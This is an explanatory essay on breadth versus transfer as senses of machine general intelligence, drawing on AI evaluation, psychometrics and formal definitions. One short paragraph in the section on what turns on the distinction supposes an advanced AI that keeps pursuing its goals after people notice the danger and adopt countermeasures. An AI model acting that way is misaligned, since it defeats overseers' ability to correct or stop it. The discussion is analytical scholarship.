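# Two meanings of general intelligence: breadth over known tasks and transfer to unseen domains

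## What it can mean to call a system general

General intelligence in a machine is the ability to do well at many different things instead of one. A system can count as general in one sense because it does well on many known tasks, and in another because it succeeds in areas that neither it nor its makers prepared for. People who have one of these abilities usually have the other, but a machine can have only one, so a claim that it is generally intelligent may be true in one sense and false in the other.

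A hypothetical office is testing two pieces of software. The first consists of five specialist programs, which play chess, translate contracts, route delivery vans, read X-rays and transcribe speech, plus a switch that sends each job to the right program. The second is a single program that does all five jobs, but worse than the specialists. The office manager then asks both for a staff rota, a job that neither was designed to do, and explains the rules. The first has no program for rotas and produces nothing. The second produces a bad rota, then a passable one, and by the end of the week a good one, without any help from its makers.

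A test can include a new job and still hide how each system did on it, if it averages that score with enough scores from old jobs. Suppose the specialists score 95 out of 100 on each of their five jobs and the newcomer scores 40. On the rota, which is new, the switchboard scores 0 and the newcomer scores 60. The switchboard still has the higher average over all six jobs, 79 to 43. If the scores were the same on every new job, the test would need five new jobs, including the rota, before the newcomer's average was higher (50 against 47.5). If the office compares worst scores instead, one new job is enough to put the newcomer ahead, because its lowest score is 40 and the switchboard's is 0.

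Switchboards of this kind exist. Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *AI Evaluation*, a survey of how researchers test AI systems, calls the technique the "big switch". The system recognizes which problem it faces and applies a ready-made solution. His example is a robot that uses its camera to tell a chessboard from a bridge table and then starts the matching program. He also reports that in 2003 Sanghi and Dowe wrote a program of fewer than 1,000 lines to take IQ tests, built around kinds of question they had already seen. Over twelve tests its scores ranged from 59 to 112.5 and averaged about 96, close to the human average of 100, but Sanghi and Dowe said plainly that the program was not intelligent.

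Douglas Detterman, editor of the psychology journal *Intelligence*, was apparently unaware of that program when he later proposed an IQ challenge for computers. The challenge had two levels, and the programmer could see the types of test beforehand only at the lower one. Detterman would consider a computer truly intelligent only if it passed the higher level. Hernández-Orallo notes that Sanghi and Dowe's program reaches only the lower level.

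### The basic terms

A task is one kind of job with some way of telling how well it was done, such as finding checkmate in two moves or summarizing a lease. A domain is a family of tasks that share rules, objects and skills, such as chess, contract law or kitchen work. Where a domain ends is partly a matter of judgement. A program that plays both chess and draughts will seem more general to someone who treats them as two domains than to someone who groups them together as board games.

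A fixed task suite is a set of tests whose tasks, or at least task types, developers know before the evaluation. Breadth is generality measured as total or average performance over such a suite. Transfer is generality measured as success in domains that the system was neither trained on nor designed for. The switchboard has more breadth on the office's original five jobs, while the newcomer's rota is evidence of transfer.

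A breadth score depends on how the tester picks the tasks, weights them and puts the results on a common scale. Hernández-Orallo gives the example of adding the scores from two problems, one scored from 0 to 1 and the other from 0 to 10,000. The second almost entirely determines the total. Still, once the tester's choices are public, anyone can work out a system's breadth from its scores.

Test scores alone cannot establish transfer, because transfer depends on the system's history. If one program retrieves an answer its programmer stored and another works out the same answer, only the second has shown any transfer, but an examiner who sees only the answers cannot tell which program is which. To claim transfer, one needs to know or control what the system and its developers had encountered beforehand.

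That requirement has become harder to satisfy with foundation models, which developers train on a very broad body of data and then use for many different tasks. The large language models behind chatbots are a familiar example. A foundation model fits neither half of the office story. It isn't literally a switchboard, because nobody wired in a separate specialist for each job. But its training data may cover chess, contracts and staff rotas, so good work on a rota need not show that it can learn an unfamiliar job.

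### Steering outcomes, and in which domains

One influential way of thinking about intelligence starts from what a system can bring about. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) proposed measuring how far a system can steer outcomes toward those it ranks highly, compared with chance. The measure is based on the share of all possible outcomes that the system ranks at least as high as the one it achieved. If that share is a thousandth, a blind pick would have done as well one time in a thousand. Yudkowsky expresses the result in bits, and each extra bit halves the odds, so one chance in 1,024 is ten bits and about one in a million is twenty. He concedes that nobody can calculate optimization power exactly for most real problems and offers it as an ideal to measure against. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) reviews it as one of several proposals.

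A chess program can have a great deal of optimization power and be useless away from the board. Yudkowsky therefore did not equate intelligence with bits of optimization in one arbitrary domain. He said this to a reader of the 2008 post who had asked how optimization power differed from wealth or political power, which also let people reach unlikely goals. He called intelligence "efficient cross-domain optimization", meaning pursuing goals effectively for the resources spent, in more than one domain.

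But which domains, and who knows about them in advance? The office switchboard steers outcomes in five domains. If the evaluator fixes those five beforehand and adds up the bits, it comes out as an excellent cross-domain optimizer. If the evaluator chooses the domains after the developers have finished their work, it may come out with nothing. The word "efficient" does not settle the matter, because the switchboard is cheap to run. It looks wasteful only if the bill includes the years that programmers spent on the specialists, and the phrase does not say whether it should. (The examples with which Yudkowsky defended the phrase lean toward unfamiliar domains, but someone who adopts the wording alone inherits the ambiguity.)

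Other definitions have the same gap. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers about 70 of them from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. Some describe breadth, such as the computer scientist Hassan Masum's "doing well at a broad range of tasks". Others describe something closer to transfer, such as the psychologist Walter Bingham's 1937 reference to an organism's ability "to solve new problems" and James Drever's 1952 reference to a capacity to meet novel situations. Legg and Hutter condensed the collection into an agent's ability to achieve goals "in a wide range of environments", adding that this implies learning and adaptation because an agent needs them to succeed so widely. That depends on how wide the range is and whether the agent or its developers have already seen the environments, since an agent built for five known environments could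 succeed in all of them without learning.

### Two descriptions of the field

AI researchers have described their subject in ways that match the two senses. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field, wrote in 1968 that AI is the science of making machines perform tasks "that would require intelligence if done by" people. The office switchboard fully meets this description, because it reads X-rays and plays good chess, and a person needs intelligence to do either. Minsky's definition doesn't require the machine itself to have any intelligence. Hernández-Orallo thinks this is part of why the field succeeded, because engineers could aim at one well-specified job and get a machine that did it more predictably than a human.

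The contrasting description defines AI as the science and engineering of getting machines to do "tasks they have never seen and have not been prepared for". *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) presents this as Hernández-Orallo's paraphrase of John McCarthy, another founder of the field. But McCarthy's own definition was "the science and engineering of making intelligent machines", and Hernández-Orallo introduced the longer wording in 2014 to go beyond that definition and emphasize learning.

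McCarthy did worry about the problem that the wording addresses. In the 1980s, AI's commercial hopes rested on expert systems, programs that hold a specialist's knowledge of one domain in explicit form. McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, called them "brittle", meaning that they were hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had contemplated. According to Chollet, McCarthy believed that better knowledge bases were the key to generality. Learning was not his main remedy, so a definition based on tasks that no one prepared for fits awkwardly with his views.

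The choice of description changes how much progress one sees. Using Minsky's description, Hernández-Orallo could list machines that outdid most humans at calculation in the nineteenth century, at chess in the 1990s, and at television quizzes and poker in the 2010s. He called this record impressive but added that no single system could do, or learn to do, all of those things. Using McCarthy's description, he found that the field in 2014 had no effective way to tell whether its machines had become more intelligent at all. Foundation models have since made his remark about single systems look dated. The measurement problem remains, because a model that can do many things may have been prepared separately for many of them.

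Chollet explains why people accept a high score as evidence of intelligence in a human but hesitate over the same score in a machine. No one is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, and the ability to learn chess is presumably good for learning other things. This inference fails for a program that reached its skill by another route. On this view, the intelligence behind a chess program belongs largely to the people who wrote it. Hernández-Orallo makes the same point about Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, when he writes that one could say the research team won the match with the help of a powerful computer.

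The argument is strongest against hand-built programs and weaker against trained systems, because those did some of the learning themselves. For a trained system, one has to ask how much experience the learning took and whether the same learning process would work on another task.

### How new, and new to whom

"Unseen" comes in degrees. For a robot that has learned to make coffee in one kitchen, a mug of a different shape is a new item within a known task, scrambling eggs is a new task in the same domain, and mending a bicycle is a new domain. Machine learning researchers routinely test how well systems handle new items by holding back some examples from training, but success with a new mug is little evidence that the robot could mend a bicycle. The boundaries between these degrees are also blurry. Making coffee in a stranger's kitchen is nominally the same task, but it may involve so many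 surprises that Chollet, who grades generalization on a scale from robustness to full generality, places it well above handling new items.

Whether a situation is new also depends on who is meeting it. Chollet calls it system-centric generalization when a system handles situations it has not met before, whatever its developers know. Developer-aware generalization is more demanding because the situation must also be new to the developers, who are in effect treated as part of the system. An IQ question could be new to Sanghi and Dowe's program the first time it ran, but Sanghi and Dowe knew that kind of question and had written the method for solving it.

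With foundation models, the reverse mismatch can occur, where a test question is new to the developers but familiar to the model. Developers collect far more training text than they could ever read, so the data may contain a question and its answer without any of them having seen it. Researchers use the term "contamination" for the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in training data. A correct answer to a contaminated question fails the developer-aware standard, just as a hard-coded answer does.

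For animals and people, evolution plays the role of the developer. A young spider spins its first web without practice, but natural selection prepared it for that task over millions of years. Humans regularly go beyond what evolution prepared them for. Chollet points out that people today cope with situations that no earlier human met during the evolution of the species. Driving on a motorway is one example. This is the nearest biological counterpart to a system succeeding in a domain that neither it nor its developers had prepared for.

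The statement "the system solved a problem it had never seen" is therefore incomplete without saying how different the problem was from those the system had seen, and who else had seen the problem.

### What turns on the distinction

Breadth over known tasks is not always evidence of transfer, since a switchboard that routes each task to one of five specialist programs has the first without the second. But no one could write a separate program for each of ten million jobs, so a system that copes with enough known tasks may have had to learn something that carries over to unknown ones. Or a large enough body of training data may substitute for ten million specialist programs. Experiments can provide evidence by training models on many tasks and then measuring how quickly they learn others.

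A test of transfer loses value as developers study it, because each published example shows them what to prepare for. A suite that was unfamiliar one year may be a fixed task suite the next. Any assessment of systems up to late 2026 therefore has to separate results on known suites, on new items of a known task type, and in domains that were new to everyone involved. A formal definition of intelligence must also specify where its tasks come from and how much preparation it allows.

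Arguments that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe also rely on generality, but they may not all require the same kind. A system might do enormous damage with skills its developers deliberately trained into it, in which case breadth, or even one narrow skill, would be enough. A scenario in which people notice the danger and respond with measures the system has never encountered seems to require transfer, since the system would have to keep pursuing its goals effectively after its opponents had changed the domain.

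## Fluid and crystallized intelligence: how psychology separated learning ability from learned skill

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists have disagreed for more than a century about why. The British psychologist Charles Spearman gave the first influential answer in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904). At a preparatory school, he compared boys' rankings in classics, French, English and mathematics with their musical ability and how well they could distinguish the pitch of two tones. He measured each relationship as a correlation, which is 0 when two rankings are unrelated and 1 when they agree perfectly. Every pair was positively correlated. The correlation was 0.83 for classics and French, 0.63 for classics and music, and 0.40, the lowest, for music and pitch. The pitch and music figures came from only 22 boys.

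The pattern of the correlations impressed Spearman as much as their size. When he listed the subjects in order, from classics to music, the correlations shrank or held level along every row except that of mathematics, which correlated at 0.45 with pitch but 0.51 with music. A single common ability would explain this pattern. If test *i* draws on the ability to a degree *a*ᵢ, and the tests have nothing else in common, then the correlation between tests *i* and *j* is *a*ᵢ × *a*ⱼ. The correlations of any two tests with a third therefore have the same ratio, whichever third test one picks. Spearman's table comes fairly close to this. The correlation of classics with French is 1.24 times that of English with French. When the third test is pitch or music instead of French, the ratio is 1.22 or 1.24 respectively, but with mathematics it is only 1.09.

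Spearman concluded that different mental activities correlate because they all draw, to varying degrees, on "some common fundamental Function", which psychologists came to call *g*. He added that it might be a group of functions, and the first serious objection to his theory started from that possibility.

### The same correlations without a general ability

Imagine three tests and a set of small, unrelated abilities, each of which counts equally toward a score. The tests could be built in either of these ways:

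| | With one general ability | With overlapping abilities only |
|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | G + P | A + B |
| Test 2 | G + Q | B + C |
| Test 3 | G + R | C + A |
| Correlation of every pair | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In both columns, any two tests have one of their two abilities in common, which gives a correlation of 1/√(2 × 2), or 0.5. The correlations are identical even though only the first column has an ability common to all three tests. The difference would show up on a fourth test. People who did well on the first three would have an advantage if it draws on G, but their earlier scores would not predict their result if it draws on two new abilities, D and E.

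Godfrey Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy Without a General Factor*, made this argument with dice. An imaginary boy's score on a "test" was the total of a set of dice, and some dice counted toward several tests. Two tests with 20 and 21 dice that share five, for example, should correlate at 5/√(20 × 21), or 0.244. Thomson and his students threw 145 dice for each of 36 boys and scored ten tests. Of these dice, 109 counted toward only one test, and none counted toward more than five. He then applied Spearman's criterion, under which a value near 1 was taken as evidence of a general factor. The average was 1.04. Thomson estimated that a psychologist would need more than a thousand subjects to have any hope of distinguishing his dice results from those produced by a real general factor.

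Spearman replied by comparing Thomson's overlaps to prearranged cards and coins. Thomson granted that he had not laid them out at random, but pointed out that they had met the criterion anyway. The textbook chapter *A Sampling Theory of Ability*, which Cambridge University Press put online in 2016, strengthens his case by deriving the same pattern from random overlap, which shows that the careful layout was not essential. The idea still has defenders, including Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009), in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*.

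Thomson called the existence of general ability "an entirely open question" as far as the mathematics went. That is a problem for anyone who wants to infer transfer to new tasks from breadth over known ones. Scores on many tasks may rise and fall together because the tasks draw on many overlapping skills, and those skills help with a new task only if it uses some of them.

### Two kinds of ability

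The distinction between fluid and crystallized intelligence arose from problems with testing adults. A single score describes a child tolerably well because children's abilities grow more or less together, but ageing and brain injury affect some abilities more than others.

The Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb saw this in patients whose surgeons had removed brain tissue to stop epileptic seizures. Brown (2016) describes several cases in *Hebb and Cattell*. One man, R.M., had lost part of his right temporal lobe. He scored 1.5 standard deviations above average on language tests but below average on tests without language, and he failed one of those completely. Another patient's IQ rose from 83 to 94 after surgeons removed both his frontal lobes. Hebb thought such patients had lost something, but that the tests were largely measuring things they had learned before the operation.

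In 1941 Hebb proposed that intellectual development involves both direct intellectual power, which peaks around adolescence and then slowly declines, and the store of solutions and ways of seeing problems that this power leaves behind. An adult can lose much of that power and still perform well using that store.

Raymond Cattell, a British psychologist working in the United States, heard Hebb present this and, in a 1943 paper, gave the two parts the names they still have. Fluid ability is a general capacity to perceive relations between things, "new or old". Crystallized ability consists of habits of judgement "long established in a particular field". Forming these habits requires fluid ability, but using them no longer does. Brown argues from the two men's letters that Cattell adapted Hebb's idea. Cattell acknowledged a large debt to Hebb in the 1943 paper, though he later maintained that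 they had reached the same position independently.

In one letter, Cattell compared crystallized ability to dead coral, whose outline shows how far the living coral once grew. On this view, a large vocabulary is stronger evidence that a person once learned words easily than that they could learn an unfamiliar system of symbols now.

### From two factors to a hierarchy

In 1963, Cattell published what he called a critical experiment on 277 American seventh and eighth graders, roughly 12 to 14 years old. *12 cognitive variables from Cattell (1963)* (Revelle, 2021) lists eight tests of verbal, spatial, reasoning and numerical ability, plus four "culture fair" tests (series, classification, matrices and topology) whose material was meant to depend little on schooling. Cattell used factor analysis to look for a small number of underlying variables behind the correlations between tests. If Spearman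 was right, one broad factor should have been enough. Cattell reported two, which correlated with each other. The culture-fair tests were mainly associated with the fluid factor, while verbal and numerical tests were associated with the crystallized one.

The result fits the theory, but all the pupils were at an age when both abilities are still growing, so the study could not show the two diverging over a lifetime. Thomson's objection applies to two factors as much as to one, because each factor may consist of smaller, overlapping abilities.

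In a study of 297 people that Cattell and his student John Horn published in 1966, two broad factors no longer seemed enough to describe differences in ability. Schneider (2025), in *Horn & Cattell (1966)*, reanalysed the ability scores with modern methods, extracting from one to five factors in turn. Two factors reproduced the original fluid and crystallized pair. Adding a third separated out speed, a fourth split visual ability from fluid reasoning, and a fifth divided the speed factor. A statistical check suggested that four factors were justified, perhaps five.

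John Carroll later reanalysed more than 460 sets of test data, and psychologists merged his results with those of Cattell and Horn. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model usually has three levels, as *More than just 1 g* describes them: a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning and crystallized knowledge below it, and narrow abilities at the bottom. Ghisletta and Lecerf (2018), in *Crystallized and Fluid Intelligence*, rate it the most comprehensive and best supported account of how test scores group together. (AI researchers have since borrowed the model to score machines.)

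Fluid ability has a larger role in the model than the other abilities. Opponents of the two-part theory argue that fluid ability is in practice almost the same as *g*, and that crystallized ability adds little to explaining how people differ. If they are right, fluid ability is largely Spearman's general factor under another name. Learning something would still differ from having learned it, because the objection concerns how much the two abilities vary independently among ordinary people. Two quite different processes could be hard to separate in that group.

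### Age and investment

Changes with age are better evidence for the separation than a single round of testing. Ghisletta and Lecerf summarize the usual finding that both abilities rise through childhood, then fluid ability starts to fall in young adulthood while crystallized ability stays level or keeps rising. A single score could not show that one ability was falling while the other was rising.

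The size of the fluid decline is less certain, because most fluid tests have a time limit and people slow down as they age. In 1936 Irving Lorge gave eleven tests to 142 adults aged from twenty to over seventy, and the older adults fell further behind on the timed tests than on the untimed ones. Slower work may therefore account for some of the apparent decline in reasoning.

Cattell's investment theory proposes that children develop crystallized skill by applying fluid ability to learning. How much skill they develop also depends on what is available to learn. *Antecedents of Interest and the Investment of Fluid Intelligence* cites Kvist and Gustafsson's argument that children from better-off homes have more opportunities to turn fluid ability into crystallized skill. After school, people's knowledge becomes more specialized. A lawyer and a mechanic, for example, learn different things,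 so no single test captures the knowledge of both.

Researchers have had difficulty confirming the investment effect, in which fluid ability predicts later growth in knowledge. In *Crystallized Intelligence, Fluid Intelligence, and Need for Cognition*, Scherrer, Breit and Preckel (2024) tested 341 German pupils twice, a year apart. Fluid scores at the first test did not significantly predict change in crystallized scores. The study covered only one year and pupils in grades 7 to 9, so it does not rule out a stronger effect in early childhood. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* (2017) mentions research in which preschoolers' self-control and attention skills predicted growth in vocabulary, but not the other way round. It also cites studies that found no investment effect, or the reverse one.

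That paper favours a rival theory called mutualism, in which abilities help one another grow. A larger vocabulary makes some reasoning easier, and reasoning helps a person learn more words. Abilities that started out separate could become correlated this way without any common source. If so, learned skill can increase learning ability as well as result from it.

### Does practice at one thing help with another?

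According to investment theory, people use general ability to acquire particular skills. Educators have long hoped that the reverse also happens, and that learning Latin or geometry trains the mind for everything else. In 1901 Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth tested that hope on a small scale. In one experiment, participants practised estimating the areas of paper shapes and then judged shapes of other sizes or forms. The improvement carried over only partly, and unevenly. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice on one task helps with another to the extent that the two share elements.

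Psychologists call such carry-over transfer, and they distinguish near transfer, to a task that resembles the practised one, from far transfer, to a task that doesn't. The best-studied modern case is training working memory, the ability to hold and update information over a few seconds. Working memory correlates with fluid intelligence, so training it seemed a plausible way to raise intelligence. In 2008 Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues reported that it worked. Their participants had practised the dual *n*-back, a task in which they followed a stream of sounds and a stream of positions and responded whenever the current sound or position matched the one a set number of steps earlier.

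Later studies mostly contradicted them. Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme (2016), in *Working Memory Training Does Not Improve Performance on Measures of Intelligence*, combined 145 experimental comparisons from 87 publications. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* (2023) reports that people who had trained in these experiments beat comparison groups by about 0.8 standard deviations on the practised tasks or close copies of them, and by about 0.3 on other working-memory tasks. Their advantage averaged less than 0.1 on non-verbal and verbal ability, reading and arithmetic.

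Much of the early disagreement came from the choice of comparison group. People who know they are in a training programme may try harder at the final test, and an untrained group doesn't control for that. A better control group does some other activity that seems equally worthwhile. *Working memory training in healthy young adults* (2017) reports a six-week randomized trial that used both kinds of control. Scores on tests of fluid intelligence rose about as much in the two control groups as in the group that trained their memory, probably because everyone was taking the tests for a second time.

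The same thing happened with other kinds of training. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) found that the apparent benefits of chess and music lessons shrank as the quality of the experiments improved. *Cognitive Training* (Gobet and Sala, 2022) describes an analysis that pooled 14 earlier meta-analyses with 21,968 participants and also covered video games. The analysis found near transfer but only negligible far transfer, which disappeared after Gobet and Sala accounted for placebo effects and the tendency of journals to publish positive results.

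These findings are weaker evidence than they seem against the idea that humans are the model of general intelligence, because "transfer" in this literature means something narrower than success in domains for which no one prepared the learner. Someone who has played chess for years and then learns to drive has succeeded in a new domain, even if the chess contributed nothing. The experiments show that a few weeks of practice at one task do not make people better learners in general. This is compatible with people being good at learning new things, which everyday life suggests they are. The experiments also provide little evidence about the effect of years of varied education, since the typical programme in the 2016 analysis lasted about ten hours.

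The results undermine the idea that people can train a skill in one domain and then use it successfully in a remote one without further learning. People mostly seem to learn each domain by working in it, helped by whatever it shares with what they already know. A machine could therefore fail its first attempt at an unfamiliar job and still meet the human standard, so it is fairer to judge it by how quickly it improves.

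### Whether the human precedent fits machines

Psychologists use intelligence tests to infer learning ability from how a person handles a few unfamiliar problems in an hour or so, rather than by observing them learn for months. This works only if test-takers have not practised the problems and have had roughly equal chances to learn whatever the problems require.

Cattell and his colleagues wrote these conditions into a formula, which Brown reproduces. In this formula, a test score is the sum of inherited ability, the effect of environment on that ability, closeness to the culture of the test, familiarity with testing, and several smaller terms such as fatigue, motivation and error. If two pupils grew up in the same town and neither has seen the test, their terms for culture and familiarity are about equal, so the difference between their scores is mostly a difference in ability.

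Spearman had already worried about this, and warned against looking for natural correlations among university students, who specialize. He preferred schools where pupils meet "on relatively equal terms". He also knew that music lessons sharpen the ear. Of the 33 children in his school sample, 11 took no lessons, and when he excluded those 11, the correlation between pitch and classics rose from 0.60 to 0.66. Equal terms are hard to arrange even with people. When Cattell and his colleagues compared American-born and immigrant children on four tests, Cattell's own "culture-free" test ranked only second for freedom from culture.

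Both conditions fail by a wide margin for machines. Taking a test once can raise a person's score on the second attempt, but practice is a much greater problem with a system whose developers can train it on millions of similar items, or whose training data may contain the test itself. Two language models also lack a shared background, because their developers chose different training data. The terms for culture and familiarity therefore do not cancel out, and outsiders cannot estimate them because developers often do not publish the data.

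Psychologists also assume, and with people rarely need to state, that the mind that acquired a skill is the one that will face the next problem. In a foundation model, a training procedure builds the skill by adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and developers commonly fix those weights before release. The released model may still pick up a task from instructions or examples in its prompt, but that is a different process from the one that gave it its knowledge. Its vocabulary therefore shows how much the training achieved but not how well the finished model can learn.

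Hebb's patients are the closest human parallel. Hebb wrote that R.M.'s conversation and his score on a standard IQ test "might easily have been convincing evidence of unimpaired intelligence" if nobody had given him other tests. Vocabulary is a good guide to reasoning in most people because most people develop in similar ways. Surgery made it a poor guide for R.M., and there was never any reason to expect it to be a good one for a machine.

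So IQ norms do not apply to machines, and neither does the presumption that a high score on one kind of puzzle predicts success elsewhere, because both rest on correlations among people. AI systems might show similar correlations, but researchers would have to measure them and then address Thomson's question about what they mean.

Hebb's basic distinction between the capacity to develop new patterns of response and the use of patterns already developed holds up better, because it doesn't require a brain, a normal childhood or a single general factor. The psychologists' practical rules also still apply: testers should choose material that is new to the test-taker, find out what practice it has had, and include a comparison that shows how much of the gain comes from the test itself. François Chollet later used this distinction in his definition of machine intelligence, which includes the amount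 of prior practice in the measurement.

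## Formal definitions of generality, 1997 to 2025

Breadth is the easier notion to turn into a formula, because it needs only scores and weights. Call the domains of a fixed task suite *D*, let *s*(*M*, *d*) be the score of system *M* in domain *d* on a scale from 0 to 1, and give each domain a weight *w*(*d*) so that the weights add up to 1. Then:

Breadth(*M*) = Σ *w*(*d*) × *s*(*M*, *d*), over all domains *d* in *D*

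A formula for transfer also needs a limit on practice, since even a capable person may be hopeless on the first day in a new domain, and a way of picking the new domains. Let *s*(*M*, *d*, *e*) be the system's score in domain *d* after an amount of experience *e*, and let *U* be a probability distribution over domains that lie outside *D* and for which nobody prepared the system. Then:

Transfer(*M*, *e*) = expected value of *s*(*M*, *d*, *e*), for a domain *d* picked at random from *U*

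The hypothetical office program that learned to write staff rotas in a week would do badly if *e* were one attempt and well if *e* were a week, so a claim about transfer is incomplete until it states *e*. (Chollet's 2019 formula also takes account of the knowledge a system starts with.)

The two formulas can rank the same systems differently. If system A scores 0.9 on known domains and 0.1 on unseen ones, while system B scores 0.7 and 0.6, A ranks higher on breadth and B on transfer. If a share *p* of the tasks in actual use comes from unseen domains, A averages 0.9 − 0.8*p* and B averages 0.7 − 0.1*p*, so B is better overall when *p* is above 2/7, or about 29 per cent.

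The share *p* can change over time. If A's developers can retrain it soon after each new domain appears, few tasks stay unseen for long and A may be the better choice, but B may be better when there is no time to retrain A.

Choosing *U* is harder than choosing the weights for a known suite, because nobody has a list of the unseen domains. *U* also cannot treat all possible domains alike, because transfer would then be impossible.

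### No free lunch

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, studied search algorithms, which try options one after another to find a good one. They proved that any gain an algorithm makes on one class of problems is offset by a loss on another. *Evolutionary Automata and Deep Evolutionary Computation* (2024) states that all algorithms that never try the same option twice perform identically when averaged over every possible problem. On that average, an algorithm that keeps moving to better nearby options does no better than one that picks options at random.

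A small game shows why. Three closed boxes each hold a coin or nothing, which makes eight possible fillings, and a player opens two of the boxes. If all eight fillings are equally likely, each unopened box has an even chance of holding a coin whatever the player has already found, so the player finds one coin on average with any strategy.

Now suppose that boxes 1 and 2 always match. A player who knows this opens box 1, then opens box 2 if there was a coin and box 3 if there wasn't. This finds 1.25 coins on average. But on the four fillings where boxes 1 and 2 differ, the same strategy finds only 0.75 on average, which brings the average over all eight back to 1. In general, according to *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014), an algorithm that beats blind search on one set of problems must on average do worse than blind search on all the others.

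By the same reasoning, transfer is possible only if the old and new domains share some structure and the system can use it. The structure may be very abstract, for example that similar actions usually have similar effects. In the box game, having watched boxes 1 and 2 match for a hundred rounds helps a player only if they keep matching, so it is useless if each new filling is a fresh random pick from all eight.

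The theorems do not rule out general intelligence in the real world. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint state that all algorithms perform equally well on a finite set of problems if and only if every problem is equally likely and the set is "closed under permutation". A set is closed under permutation if shuffling a problem's values among its options always gives another problem in the set. The matching boxes fail this condition, because if the only coin is in box 3, moving it to box 2 breaks the match. Igel and Toussaint add that such sets are a negligible fraction of all possible sets, and that the problems people meet in practice are unlikely to form one.

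In 2008, Yudkowsky accepted that no mind could optimize in every possible universe, since most are featureless noise, and described the human domain as something like "not too complicated processes in low-entropy lawful universes". So *U* has to favour domains with some regularity, and a system's transfer score depends on which regularities *U* favours.

### When success on many tasks predicts success on the next

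Transfer may depend on structure that tasks share. In *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, Baxter (2000) worked out when a good record on many tasks is evidence that a system has found that structure, provided the tasks all come from one source.

In ordinary machine learning, developers give a program a set of candidate rules, and the program picks the one that best fits its data. A set that is too small may contain no good rule, and choosing well from one that is too large takes a lot of data. Baxter wanted the program to learn the set itself. He placed it in an "environment" of related tasks, where a probability distribution *Q* determines how likely each task is to turn up. In handwriting recognition, for example, telling A from all other characters is one task and telling B from all others is another, and straightening tilted characters helps with both. The program receives *n* tasks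 drawn at random from *Q*, with *m* examples of each, and looks for one set of rules that contains a good rule for as many of those tasks as possible.

Baxter proved that if *n* and *m* are large enough, then with high probability:

expected error on a new task from *Q* ≤ average error on the *n* tasks + ε

Both errors are those of the best rule in the set, and ε is a margin that shrinks as *n* and *m* grow. The program still has to find the best rule for the new task, but a well-chosen set lets it do so from far fewer examples. Baxter's result therefore concerns transfer after limited experience of the new task, not success without any.

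The bound limits only the average error, so errors on some new tasks can still be large. If the average error on the *n* tasks is 0.05 and the margin is also 0.05, the expected error on a new task is at most 0.10, so at most one new task in five can have an error of 0.5 or more.

For a margin of 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence, Baxter's proof requires about 130,000 tasks even if the program has almost no choice between sets of rules, and more if it has a wide choice. That many tasks are enough, but a program may need far fewer. Baxter mentions an experiment in which a program learned a measure of similarity from 400 Japanese characters and then used it to learn 2,600 others.

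Breadth is therefore evidence of transfer if the suite is a random sample of tasks, the new tasks come from the same source, and the suite is large compared with the system's capacity to handle each task separately. But this evidence applies only to tasks from *Q*. A new Japanese character, for example, is a new task in a familiar domain. To test transfer to new domains, testers would have to sample whole domains and hold some back.

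Baxter's bound covers new tasks only if testers draw the test tasks at random from the same distribution. Fifty board games are a sample of board games, so a high score on them puts no limit on a robot's errors in a kitchen. The bias is less obvious when testers prefer tasks that are easy to mark, but the bound then doesn't cover tasks that are hard to mark.

Training on the suite is a subtler problem, because Baxter's program also trains on the tasks in its sample. His bound still holds because it requires more tasks when the program has more freedom to fit them. The makers of a switchboard can give it as much freedom as they want by adding a specialist for every task. Suppose an office has 1,000 kinds of job and tests a system on 50 of them, picked at random. A system that can do 600 of the 1,000 will score about 60 per cent, give or take seven points. If it scores exactly 60, its developers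 can write a specialist for each of the 20 jobs it failed. Its test score rises to 100 per cent, but it can do only 62 per cent of all the jobs, up from 60.

The gain would be larger if fixing those 20 failures also helped with other jobs. We would need experiments to find out whether training on many tasks has that effect on real models.

### All computable environments

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter avoided choosing a suite by including every environment that a computer could simulate. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they describe an agent that takes actions and receives observations and rewards in return. Their measure of an agent π is:

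Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ), over all computable environments μ

*V*(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ, which Legg and Hutter cap at 1. *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much. Critics had objected that the no-free-lunch theorems make universal intelligence impossible. Legg and Hutter replied that the theorems assume equal weights, which their measure does not use. (The weights themselves are disputed: *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the wide range of environments but rejects the preference for simple ones.)

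Legg and Hutter informally describe intelligence as the ability to deal with a range of possibilities that "cannot be wholly anticipated", which is close to transfer. They point out that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it. Their formula gives Deep Blue a very low score, below that of a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have been rewarded.

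But the formula has the form of a breadth score, a weighted sum over a set of environments that the definition fixes in advance. Novelty matters only because that set is infinite, so no developer could prepare the agent for each environment individually. The agent is also not told which environment it is in, and slow learning can reduce its reward.

Even so, an agent could in principle come close to the highest possible score through preparation. The weights add up to no more than 1, so some finite list of environments accounts for all but a thousandth of the total weight. An agent prepared as well as possible for that list would come within a thousandth of that maximum score. Legg and Hutter accept consequences of this kind. In reply to the objection that a machine might succeed by using a gigantic table of stored answers, they write that they "simply do not care" how inefficient an agent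 is, provided it succeeds widely enough.

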